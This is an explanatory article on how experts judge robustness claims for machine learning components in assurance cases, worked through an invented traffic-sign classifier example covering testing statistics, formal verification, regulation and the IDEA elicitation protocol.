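# Structured expert judgement of machine learning robustness claims in assurance cases

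## What is a robustness claim, and why does accepting it take judgement?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards and regulations require one.

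The top claim of an assurance case is the statement that the developer wants others to accept, for instance that a braking system is safe on public roads. Nobody can test a statement that broad directly, so the writer of the case breaks it into sub-claims, and those into narrower ones, until a single document can support each claim at the bottom. Such a document is called an evidence item, and it may be a test report, a proof, an analysis or a record. An inference step is the move from a group of sub-claims up to the claim above them. It can fail even when every sub-claim is true, because the group may leave something out. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference step or an evidence item, such as the testers having used last year's camera, rather than a general unease about neural networks.

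Engineers commonly write these cases in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation is a standardised diagram format that shows claims as goals and evidence as solutions, with separate symbols for strategies, contexts, assumptions and justifications. Claims, Arguments, Evidence is a simpler format that links a claim to its support through an argument node containing the reasoning.

Robustness is the ability of a system to maintain stated acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, divide it into two main kinds. Adversarial robustness concerns deliberate attacks, such as putting stickers on a stop sign so that a car's software mistakes it for another sign. Non-adversarial robustness concerns natural changes, such as fog, blur, an ageing sensor, or a difference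 between the developers' data and the data the system receives in use. Evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under another, so a reviewer cannot check the bare statement that a model "is robust". A well-formed robustness claim names what is being assessed, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions under which it must do so, and the acceptance criterion that separates passing from failing.

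### A traffic-sign classifier

In an invented example, a car maker claims that its traffic-sign classifier, a neural network that names the signs in camera images, misreads at most 1 sign in 1,000 under listed weather and camera conditions. The object is one numbered version of the network, running on the car's own computer with images from the car's own camera. A retrained network would need a new assessment. The behaviour is naming the sign correctly, counted once per sign rather than once per video frame. The conditions are rain, fog, glare, darkness, lens dirt and sensor noise, each up to a stated level. The acceptance criterion is at most 1 misread sign in 1,000. The claim does not cover stickers or other attacks, which would need a separate claim with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do.

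Paterson and colleagues derive the figure for stop signs from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, perhaps judged against a careful and competent human driver, and the number of signs a car meets over that distance. If a car passes 200 signs in 1,000 miles, and the safety engineers can accept one misread sign in 5,000 miles, the classifier may misread 1 sign in 1,000. Their own worked example sets the requirement per frame, because a camera films each sign many times as the car approaches. The software must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

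That example comes from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method for building the safety case of a machine learning component. AMLAS has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument pattern, a template that the developers fill in. The requirements must include at least one on performance and one on robustness, and most of the support for a robustness requirement comes from the verification stage. The argument from that stage, adapted to the sign classifier, fits in four rows.

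| Sub-claim | Evidence item | A possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misreads at most 1 in 1,000 of the signs in the verification images | Test report | Labellers gave some images the wrong sign name |
| The verification images are sufficient to check what the requirement intends | Written justification of the image set | Few of the images show heavy rain |
| The testers worked independently of the developers | Records of who held the images, and when | A developer tuned the network on some of them |
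| The test platform represents the platform in the car | Comparison of the two platforms | The car runs a compressed copy of the network |

A reader may infer the top claim from these four sub-claims. AMLAS has a parallel branch for cases where a mathematical proof of some property is feasible. The whole argument also depends on an explicit assumption in AMLAS that the car's safety engineers gave the component the right requirements.

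### Where judgement enters

A test shows how a system behaves under particular conditions. An auditor has the broader job, according to Owotogbe and colleagues, of judging whether the collected evidence is adequate for the stated objective. In the sign example, the auditor must first judge whether the evidence can be trusted. People label road images largely by hand, and Paterson and colleagues expect them to make mistakes, so they propose training the labellers and checking random samples. Even a few mistakes matter under a strict criterion. If labellers name 5 signs in 1,000 wrongly, a perfect classifier will seem to misread about 5 in 1,000 and fail, while a classifier that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes may pass. Someone has to decide whether the spot checks were good enough to support a claim about 1 in 1,000.

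Sound evidence can still come from conditions that differ from those the system will meet. In the York example, the images come from Germany although the vehicle will drive in the United Kingdom, so the team removes signs that do not occur on British roads. The camera also differs from the one on the vehicle, but according to Paterson and colleagues the two have comparable characteristics and identical resolution. Synthetic images make up for a shortage of heavy rain. These answers are reasonable, but they are not proofs. The score on the synthetic images cannot show whether synthetic rain hides a sign the way real rain does, so someone who knows cameras and weather has to judge that.

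Accepting the claim also takes judgement about how well it fits real use. Domain experts choose which conditions to list and the range of each. The York list has six features: rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, obscuration of the sign and damage to it. Their levels give 1,728 combinations, though some will never occur. Snow is not among the weather features, although a snow-covered sign might count as obscured. Paterson and colleagues concede that assuring the completeness of such a description is still a subject of research. They also report that a team that had applied AMLAS to an AI system supporting prostate cancer diagnosis had to revisit its hazard analysis after deployment, because hazardous conditions had emerged that nobody had identified at the design stage. In one of them, the system correctly classified a case as positive but marked too little of the tissue.

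Even a complete list of conditions does not show how often each one occurs. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system will meet in use, and an overall failure rate means little without it. Suppose dense fog surrounds 2% of the signs a car passes, and the classifier misreads 1 in 25 of those signs and 1 in 5,000 of the rest. Its average error rate is then just under 1 in 1,000, so the claim is true, but its error rate in dense fog is 40 times the claimed 1 in 1,000. A reviewer has to ask whether the car maker meant the criterion to hold on average or in every listed condition, and whether the average reflects the roads where the car will be sold.

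### Failure rate and confidence

The 1 in 1,000 is the classifier's failure rate under particular conditions. Confidence is the probability a person assigns to the claim being true. An engineer can, without contradiction, be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 and only 40% confident that it is at most 1 in 10,000.

Testing only partly connects the two. Suppose testers draw *n* signs at random from the operational profile and the classifier reads all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, the chance of this result would be below 0.999^*n*, which drops under 5% at *n* = 2,995. Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a classifier with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would pass the test less than one time in twenty. That differs from a 95% probability that the claim is true. The calculation also assumes that the draw was random, that the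 labels were right and that the test camera behaved like the one in the car. An expert who doubts any of these assumptions may have much less than 95% confidence in the claim after a flawless test, and one who has other good evidence may have more.

The expert's remaining doubt can matter more than the claimed error rate. Suppose an expert is 95% confident that the classifier misreads at most 1 in 1,000 signs, but has no opinion on how bad it is if that claim is false. The probability that the classifier misreads the next sign could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 1 in 20. This is an upper bound rather than an estimate, because nobody believes that a sign classifier might fail every time. If the car maker tightened the claim to 1 in 10,000 and the expert's confidence stayed at 95%, the bound would hardly change.

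### Structured expert judgement

Such confidence usually comes from a reviewer who reads the case and writes that the evidence appears adequate. Readers cannot tell whether the reviewer means 70% or 99%, since words like "adequate" and "likely" mean different things to different people. They also do not know how often the reviewer has been right, or whether a colleague with the same documents would have agreed.

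Structured expert judgement means obtaining judgements from several experts by a documented procedure that fixes the questions, the rounds, the scoring and how the answers are combined. For the sign classifier, an analyst might ask six experts to give, privately and with reasons, the probability that the true misread rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The analyst might also check each expert's calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities match outcomes, by asking questions whose answers the analyst knows or will learn. If an expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the things they call 90% probable prove true. The procedure produces a record that others can examine, with numbers they can compare, but the group can still be wrong, for example if all six experts rely on the same flawed test report.

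Analysts have used expert elicitation where data are scarce, for example in studies of earthquake hazard and nuclear-waste storage. Its use on machine learning claims is much less developed. AMLAS relies on domain experts to set the ranges of conditions, review the requirements and suggest hard test images, but Paterson and colleagues describe this work as reviews and discussions, without a procedure for scoring or combining the experts' answers. No published study appears to have run a full elicitation with human experts on a machine learning robustness case and measured their review time against their accuracy. Much of the evidence for the method therefore comes from other fields.

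### Who has to judge

The developer judges the claim first because, under AMLAS, it builds the safety case alongside the component. An independent assessor may come next, often with less information. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which only lets an auditor query the system and observe its outputs, from white-box access to its internal parameters and from access to documentation, data and internal test results. Of the four sub-claims about the sign classifier, an assessor with only black-box access could test the first with new images but could say little about the developers' independence. A regulator may then have to decide whether the developer and the assessor did enough.

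In the European Union, the main legal text is Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and paragraph 5 covers attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. Neither paragraph sets a numerical threshold. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but the article does not require them to do the same for robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. Technical standards may eventually narrow the room for interpretation, but the project page of DIN, the German standards institute, still lists the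 European standard on accuracy and robustness as a draft (*AI trustworthiness framework*).

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are high-risk because they are regulated products under Annex I or safety components of such products.

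Article 15 does not apply directly to the car maker in the example. The copy of Annex I at artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the laws on motor vehicle approval in Section B, and the amended Act applies only a handful of its articles directly to products covered by that section. Article 15's requirements can still reach these products through the law of their own sector. In civil aviation, for instance, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules. Article 15 does apply directly to Section A products, which include medical devices, although the Commission may limit it where sector law already gives equivalent protection. Some high-risk systems also need to be assessed by an outside conformity assessment body, which may assess only the types of AI system it is designated for.

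## What must an expert check in the evidence for one claim?

Developers mostly support robustness claims with attack tests, formal verification, statistical tests, and tests on corrupted or shifted data. If a report rates a traffic-sign classifier "99% robust", it may mean that attackers failed to fool the classifier on 99% of the test images, that formal verification proved its answer stable for 99% of them, or that the classifier read 99% of the signs correctly in artificial fog. An expert needs different knowledge to check each of these results.

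### Attack testing

To support a claim about deliberate attacks, testers look for input changes, within the limits of the threat model, that make the system err. They report robust accuracy, the share of inputs the system still handles correctly. For a language model, they usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a response the developer had tried to prevent.

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers may miss a weakness that others with better tools or more time could find. If a classifier withstands the testers' attacks on 70% of the images, its true robust accuracy under that threat model is at most 70%, and better testers may find that it is lower.

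Published robustness figures have often fallen when researchers retested the models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews several cases. In 2020, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with a fixed set of attacks. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Their method became the basis of a public leaderboard, but Guo and colleagues later found a stronger test for 16 of 20 defended models. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues re-examined a family of defences that use a generative model to clean an image before classifying it. The reported robustness fell sharply when they corrected faulty calculations in the earlier evaluations and repeated the random steps enough times.

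In an example that Talluri cites, Geisler and colleagues raised the attack success rate against a defended language model from 2% to 50%. If a safety case had used the 2% figure to support a claim that at most 5% of attacks succeed, the new result would refute that claim, even though nobody had changed the model.

These are Talluri's summaries of other groups' work, and he chose papers about problems in evaluation, so they do not show what share of all published defences would fail. The 2020 result is the strongest evidence because it covers many models rather than one striking failure.

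A good average can also hide a weakness to a particular attack. Talluri describes a 2023 study in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attack types at 20 strengths. Some models had improved on average, but accuracy against the worst attack for each model was below random guessing. A reviewer must check whether a reported figure is an average or a worst case, and which of the two the claim needs.

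Most of these checks need a specialist in machine learning security. The specialist checks whether the testers knew how the defence worked and adapted their attacks to it, how many attempts they made, and whether stronger attacks have appeared since. For a language model, someone must also check the rule for counting a response as a failure. A domain expert judges whether the threat model gives the attacker realistic knowledge and access.

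This information can be hard to find. In *Towards Assurance of LLM Adversarial Robustness using Ontology-Driven Argumentation*, Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) observe that much of what engineers know about attacks and defences is scattered across code, data, documents and people's heads. They sketch an assurance case that links each attack success rate to the model and conditions that produced it, and includes known attacks as counterclaims. A reviewer could then see which claims a new attack threatens. They have not yet evaluated this early proposal on real systems.

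### Formal verification

A formal verification tool takes a network, an input and a limit on how far that input may change, then tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every change within the limit. Many tools turn this into a logic problem and pass it to a solver, which returns a proof, a counterexample, or no result in the time allowed. ISO/IEC 24029-2, part of an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, covers such methods.

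A proof covers every input in the region, which no number of tests can do. Suppose a tool proves that the classifier gives one photograph of a stop sign the same label under any pattern of noise that changes each pixel by at most 2 of its 256 brightness levels. The proof does not apply to another photograph, or to dense fog, which changes the pixels far more.

The answer can also be stable but wrong. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every image, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. A proof of robustness supports a claim that the model reads its input correctly only if someone has checked that the stable answer is right.

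Solver-based methods also scale poorly to large networks and detailed inputs. When a tool finds a counterexample, it does not show how common such inputs are. Suppose it proves stability around 900 of 1,000 photographs and finds counterexamples around the other 100. The classifier might misread one in a billion of the possible variations of those 100 photographs, or half of them. Dong and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability of failure, because every practical application has some acceptable level of risk. That makes sense for rain and fog, but less so for an attacker, who may search for the rare inputs that the classifier misreads.

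A specialist in formal methods has to check that the property in the tool matches the claim in the assurance case, that the report counts unanswered cases as unproven, and that the network in the proof is the one in the car. Even how the car's computer rounds numbers can affect whether the proof applies. The specialist also has to check the tool itself, since Talluri reports that He and colleagues found bugs in three established verifiers. A camera engineer then has to judge whether the proven region corresponds to any change the camera will encounter on the road.

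### Statistical testing

In a statistical test, testers draw inputs at random from the operational profile and count the failures, without needing to know how the network works. By the earlier calculation, 2,995 independent signs without a failure support a claimed failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. A reviewer can check this sample size quickly by dividing 3 by the target rate, which gives 3,000. A claim of 1 in 10,000 would need about 30,000 signs.

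Before they start, testers must decide how many failures they will accept. To allow one misread sign at the same confidence, they need 4,742 signs. If the network is retrained after a failure, a perfect score on the same images is not independent evidence, because the developers may have fitted the new network to those images. The reviewer therefore needs a record of every earlier run as well as the final one.

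Even a well-planned test does not support the claim if its images differ from what the car will encounter in use. The earlier classifier misreads 1 in 25 signs in dense fog and 1 in 5,000 of the rest. If dense fog surrounds 5% of the signs where the car will be sold, the classifier's true failure rate is about 1 in 460, more than twice the limit. Its chance of reading all 2,995 test signs correctly is only about 0.1% if 5% of them are in dense fog, but 55% if the testers went out only on days without it. The score alone cannot show that fog was missing, so someone who knows the roads and the climate has to compare the images with the conditions there.

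Repeated scenes can also reduce the number of independent results in a test. Suppose the 2,995 images are video frames of only 100 signs, with about 30 frames of each. In the worst case, the classifier reads either all the frames of a sign correctly or none of them, so the test contains only 100 independent results. A perfect score on 100 signs supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 34 at 95% confidence, which is far higher than 1 in 1,000.

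The effective number of independent images usually lies between the number of signs and the number of images. A common approximation from survey statistics divides the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of images per sign and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same sign. With 30 images per sign and a correlation of 0.1, the 2,995 images count as about 770 independent ones and support an upper limit of roughly 1 in 260 on the failure rate. A statistician can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, because there are no failures that could cluster by sign, and so has to estimate it from other tests or count each sign only once.

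A classifier with a perfect test score may still fail too often, because it may repeat the labellers' mistakes. If 2 labels in 1,000 are wrong, a classifier that matches all 2,995 labels is wrong on about 2 in 1,000 of these images, which is twice the limit.

More often the classifier disagrees with a few labels, and the testers look at those images again. They may rightly decide that the labeller was wrong and the classifier right. But if they recheck only the disagreements, they will miss the signs that both got wrong in the same way. For a limit as strict as 1 in 1,000, a second team should label the whole set without seeing the first labels or the classifier's answers, and an expert on road signs should settle the disputes.

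### Tests on corrupted or shifted data

Dense fog is rare, so testers often add it to existing photographs with software. They apply fog, blur or noise at several strengths and measure the failure rate at each. They may also collect real images that differ from the training data, perhaps from another country or camera, a difference engineers call a distribution shift.

These tests show where performance starts to fall, for instance from 1 misread sign in 2,000 in light fog to 1 in 25 in dense fog. The expert needs other evidence to judge how often dense fog occurs, whether the artificial fog resembles real fog, and how the classifier performs in conditions that were not tested.

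Testing each condition separately requires more results as the number of conditions grows. If the car maker wants to show a limit of 1 in 1,000 separately for six conditions at five strengths each, with 95% confidence in each case, it needs 30 × 2,995 = 89,850 results. For all 1,728 combinations in the University of York's stop-sign example, it would need more than 5 million. Testers can save labelling work by applying every corruption to the same photographs, but they still have only 2,995 different scenes, so an unusual junction missing from the photographs is missing from every test. In practice, experts have to decide which conditions are similar enough to test together.

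A camera engineer should compare the artificial fog with real fog, ideally in photographs of the same place. A machine learning engineer should check whether the developers trained the network with the same fog software. If they did, a high score may only show that the network has learned to handle that software's fog. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to record the tool, its version and its main settings, and to explain any change from the defaults. Settings matter because a tester can turn a failure into a pass by choosing weaker fog. A road or weather specialist has to confirm that the strongest setting is as severe as the worst conditions in the claim.

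### Turning local results into a failure rate

Tests on separate conditions show how often the classifier fails in each, and the operational profile shows how often each condition occurs. Dong and colleagues combine the two in a reliability model for classifiers. Its result is the probability that the classifier gets the next random input wrong. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, each small enough for all its inputs to have the same correct label. Analysts estimate the shortest distance between two examples with different labels and make the cells smaller than that.
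2. Estimate the share of real inputs that will fall into each cell, using data from operation.
3. Estimate the failure rate in each cell by drawing random inputs from it and counting the classifier's mistakes.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of the inputs, and add the results.

With *m* cells, where Op*ᵢ* is the share of inputs in cell *i* and *λᵢ* is the failure rate there, the overall failure rate is

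*λ* = Op₁*λ*₁ + Op₂*λ*₂ + … + Op*ₘλₘ*

The numbers here are invented, and there are only three cells so that the arithmetic is easier to follow. Real cells would be far smaller than a whole type of weather.

| Cell | Share of signs | Failure rate | Share × failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.90 | 0.0002 | 0.00018 |
| Rain | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.00016 |
| Dense fog | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00060 |
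| All signs | 1.00 | | 0.00094 |

The total is just under 1 in 1,000, and almost two thirds of it comes from the 2% of signs in dense fog. If 3% of the signs are in dense fog and 89% are in clear weather, the total rises to 1.24 in 1,000 and the claim is false. A small mistake about how common fog is can therefore matter more than a large one about the classifier's performance on clear days.

The failure rates are themselves estimates. Suppose the fog figure comes from 6 mistakes in 200 images, and treat every other number as exact. The standard error of the fog rate is then about 0.012. Multiplying it by the 2% share gives 0.00024, and the model's 97.5% upper bound for the overall failure rate is

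0.00094 + 1.96 × 0.00024 ≈ 0.0014

The best estimate meets the criterion but the upper bound does not. Even 2,000 fog images with the same proportion of mistakes would only lower the bound to about 0.0011.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the full method on a simple dataset in which every input is a point in a square. They divide the square into 62,500 cells and estimate a weighted overall failure rate of 0.49%. An unweighted average over the cells gives 0.30%. The weighted rate is higher because many of the points lie near the boundary between the classes, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

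Anyone citing this result as evidence would have to check the published numbers. The table gives a mean of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899, but the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.0088 for that mean and variance. The same mismatch appears for the other two datasets of this type. The figures agree if the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations. This is the most likely explanation, but a reviewer would need to confirm it.

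The classifier's ordinary test error on the same dataset was 1.8%, almost four times the model's estimate. If the test points came from the operational profile, both figures estimate the same quantity. A small test set might explain the gap, and so might the way the model handles empty cells, which contain no collected data and therefore have no known label. For these cells, the analysts draw random points, label them with the classifier and take the most common label as correct. If the classifier gives nearly every point in an empty cell the same wrong label, the model will estimate a low failure rate there.

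Dong and colleagues justify this step by assuming that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. This is one of seven assumptions they state, and experts have to judge whether each holds for the system under review. A traffic specialist has to judge whether the collected data represent the operational profile. Dong and colleagues concede that the data may not, because developers normally collect balanced training data, in which rare types of input are as well represented as common ones. Image specialists have to judge whether each cell has a single correct label and whether all variations within a cell are equally likely. A statistician has to judge whether the cell estimates are independent. The failure-rate measure also relies on successive inputs being independent, but successive frames from a moving car are not.

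Photographs pose a further difficulty because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into a few numbers, 8 or 16 in their experiments on two standard image datasets, and estimate the operational profile from those. They then test only a random sample of small regions around known images. This requires the seventh assumption, that most of the uncertainty comes from sampling the regions and that errors in the estimated profile and local failure rates are negligible. A reviewer should ask for evidence for this assumption, because in the three-cell example an error of one percentage point in the share of fog was enough to reverse the conclusion.

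Dong and colleagues also tried the method on a wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. They trained one version of its network on deliberately altered images to make it harder to fool. The same kind of training had reduced the estimated failure rate in their earlier experiments, but here a standard measure of detection performance fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a loss can make the whole component less reliable. A robustness score alone would not show this loss, so a developer who reports better robustness should also report any change in ordinary accuracy.

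### Access, cost and sufficiency

These checks require more knowledge than one reviewer is likely to have, and documents that a developer may not want to share. In an October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues tried to set out what a robustness audit should cover. They searched 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement, and 81.2% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". The requirement to check the quality of the test data had the second-highest agreement, at 87.5%.

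The study recommends a written policy on what the auditor may inspect and for how long. The audit report should explain how any restriction limits the conclusion. Suppose the car maker built its classifier on a network from another company. An auditor who cannot see that company's training data cannot rule out that the network was trained on some of the test images. Two respondents raised this kind of dependence on outside suppliers. The researchers added a 44th requirement to cover it, but the practitioners never rated that requirement.

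An external auditor may see less than an internal one but be more independent of the people who built the system. Owotogbe and colleagues want the report to state who chose the auditor, who paid, and whether the auditor had helped to develop the system.

Money and time also limit the evidence. According to the study, auditors should report the resources they needed and whether a shortage reduced the testing. If it did, they should narrow the conclusion to what they assessed. A team that had the resources to test only light fog may have good evidence about light fog, but it cannot support a claim about all fog.

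The study distinguishes whether the data include the people, cases and conditions in the claim from whether they include enough of each for a reliable result. A set of 2,995 road sign images, three of them foggy, covers fog, but three images are too few to give a useful failure rate for fog. Owotogbe and colleagues set no general minimum because they think thresholds should depend on the domain and the risk, so the expert still has to decide how much data is enough.

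The survey is weak evidence that the requirements work. Of 1,720 people invited, 143 replied. About 40% of the respondents in the final sample had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. The researchers also acknowledge that people tend to agree with principles that sound sensible. Nobody has yet tested the requirements in real audits, or shown that two auditors who follow them would reach similar conclusions.

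### Checking one test report

One evidence item for the traffic-sign classifier might be a two-page report stating that the network classified all 2,995 test signs correctly. The table lists what reviewers would have to read or do before relying on that report. A problem in any row is a possible defeater. Supplying a missing document can fix some problems, but others require a new test.

| Question | What reviewers read or do | Who can judge the answer |
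|---|---|---|
| Did the testers use the same network, computer and camera as the car? | Compare version numbers in the claim, the test report and the release record | Software and camera engineers |
| Did the testers fix the sample size and pass mark in advance? | Read the dated test plan and the log of all earlier runs | Statistician |
| Does the sample size support 1 in 1,000? | Repeat the calculation with the actual number of failures | Statistician |
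| Do the images match the operational profile? | Compare the weather, light and road types in the images with traffic and weather records | Road and weather specialists |
| Are the results independent? | Count the distinct signs and journeys, and search for near-identical images | Data specialist and statistician |
| Did the test images stay out of training? | Compare the two image sets and read the access records | Machine learning engineer |
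| Are the labels right? | Arrange a second, blind labelling and read the decisions on disputed signs | Road-sign expert |
| Does artificial fog or rain resemble the real thing? | Check the software settings and compare samples with real photographs | Camera engineer |
| Did the testers leave anything out? | Read the list of discarded images and the reason for each | Statistician and road specialist |
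| What could the reviewers not inspect? | List the missing data and documents, and the parts of the claim that depend on them | Lead reviewer, with the specialists concerned |
| Is the result still current? | Read the record of changes to the network, camera and sales region since the test | Software engineer and road specialist |

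## How are experts' judgements drawn out in a structured way?

After checking a test report, each expert will have an opinion on how far it supports the robustness claim. Elicitation turns these opinions into answers that an analyst can compare, score and combine. One elicitation protocol, IDEA, is named after its steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study each question and answer it privately, discuss the group's answers, and then answer again in private. An analyst then combines the second answers mathematically.

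Researchers in Australia developed IDEA for biosecurity decisions and refined it in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency started in 2011. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes each step for conservation scientists. A panel on the traffic-sign classifier could use the same steps with some changes.

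### The panel and the evidence pack

Structured elicitation involves a coordinator, a facilitator to lead the discussion, an analyst to process the answers, and a "problem owner", who needs the result. One person can fill several roles if this creates no conflict of interest. For example, if the problem owner is the car maker's safety manager, someone else should lead the discussion.

Hemming and colleagues cite evidence that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are poor predictors of the quality of an expert's estimates. Past performance on similar questions is a better predictor, but organisers seldom have a record of it. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend inviting people with varied training and backgrounds who can understand the questions, and aiming for a panel of 10 to 20. Panels seem to gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12 members, and discussion is harder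 in a large group. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model*, a study of the spread of an oyster parasite, split 18 experts into two groups in the belief that discussion works best with fewer than ten people.

A robustness claim complicates this advice because its evidence spans several specialisms. A statistician can judge the sample size of the sign test but may know little about fog. If the organisers put the fog questions only to people who know cameras and weather, two or three people may answer each one. They could instead ask the whole panel about the claim and let the specialists explain their findings in the discussion. The statistician's second answer would then depend partly on trust in the camera engineer, so the panel would have fewer independent opinions than members.

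Next, the organisers put together an evidence pack. For the sign classifier, it would contain the exact claim, the test report and the records that the specialists used to check it. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background information until after the first answers, because experts may stay too close to any figures in it. An assurance panel cannot follow this advice fully, since its task is to judge the evidence. The organisers can still leave out the developer's confidence figure and sales summary. They can also ask each expert for a probability before anyone opens the pack, since they will need it later to see how much the evidence changed the experts' minds.

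### Writing a question with a checkable answer

If the organisers ask, "How robust is the classifier in bad weather?", one expert may think of drizzle and another of dense fog. One may count video frames and another signs. If they all answer "very", no later event could show that they were wrong.

A better question describes a measurement that someone could make, even if nobody ever does:

> An independent team draws 100,000 signs at random from those that cars of this model pass on British public roads in 2027, leaving out signs where the weather or the state of the camera exceeds the levels in the claim. Version 4.2 of the network, running on the car's own computer and camera, names each sign once. Two road-sign experts label each sign without seeing the network's answer, and a third settles disagreements. How many of the 100,000 signs will the network misread?

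The claimed limit of 1 in 1,000 corresponds to 100 misread signs out of 100,000, but chance makes the match inexact. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.95 in 1,000 would meet the claim but still misread more than 100 signs over a quarter of the time. With a million signs, it would exceed the corresponding limit of 1,000 only about 5% of the time. Because the sample is imaginary, the organisers can make it large enough for chance to matter little.

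Hemming and colleagues suggest that at least two subject specialists, ideally from outside the panel, review the draft questions. Some ambiguities still emerge only when experts compare answers. In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, an Australian defence study, Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues found that one of their questions had two equally valid meanings, so they split it. The sign question may also need splitting into one version about the average and another about each listed condition.

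For a quantity such as the number of misread signs, IDEA uses a four-step format. Adapted to the classifier from the wording in the defence study, the questions are:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of misread signs?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible number?
3. Realistically, what is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

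The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage experts from giving limits too wide to be useful. The minimum is 50% because a lower figure implies that the truth is more likely to lie outside the interval than inside it, which is rarely what people mean.

Suppose an expert answers 40, 180, 80 and 70%. Another may have given a 95% interval, so the analyst converts all the intervals to the same level before comparing them. If *L* is the lowest estimate, *U* the highest, *B* the best, *C* the expert's stated confidence and *S* the common level, the guide's formulas are

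lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

At a common confidence level of 90%, this expert's interval runs from about 29 to 209 misread signs. The conversion is rough and assumes no particular probability distribution, but experts who think it misrepresents their beliefs can correct it in the second round. Experts often ask why they must state a confidence level if the analyst then changes the interval. Hemming and colleagues reply that this procedure reduced overconfidence in an earlier study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues.

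The interval contains the limit of 100, so the expert is unsure whether the claim is true, but the four answers do not reveal how unsure. The analyst could fit a probability distribution to them, although IDEA has no standard method for doing so. It is simpler to ask for the probability directly, and IDEA has a three-step format for this:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible probability that the network will misread at most 100 of the signs?
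2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible probability?
3. Realistically, what is your best estimate of the probability?

There is no fourth step because it would ask experts how confident they are in their own stated confidence. An answer of 0.75, 0.97 and 0.90 therefore gives a best estimate of 0.90 and a range of 0.75 to 0.97, with no stated level of confidence in that range. Experts who dislike probabilities may find it easier to estimate how many of 100 classifiers with similar evidence would meet the limit.

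### The probability of the claim, or the change in it

Let *C* be the claim that the classifier meets its limit, and *E* the evidence, such as the flawless test on 2,995 signs. The prior, P(*C*), is the probability an expert gives the claim before seeing the evidence. P(*C*|*E*), read as "the probability of *C* given *E*", is the probability the expert gives it after seeing the evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, regard P(*C*|*E*) as a natural measure of confidence in a claim. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building assurance cases under strict rules of argument. They warn that P(*C*|*E*) can be high because P(*C*) was already high. An expert who trusts the car maker might start at 0.88, read the test report and finish at 0.90, in which case the report added almost nothing. The trust may be reasonable, for instance if the maker's last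 three classifiers performed well on the road, but the maker should then cite that record as evidence so that others can check it.

To measure the contribution of the evidence, the analyst compares the two probabilities. The Eells measure takes their difference and the Keynes measure takes the logarithm of their ratio. For an expert who moves from 0.6 to 0.9, they are

Eells(*C*, *E*) = P(*C*|*E*) − P(*C*) = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3

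Keynes(*C*, *E*) = log [P(*C*|*E*) / P(*C*)] = log (0.9 / 0.6) = log 1.5

The natural logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.41. Both measures are zero if the evidence makes no difference and negative if it counts against the claim.

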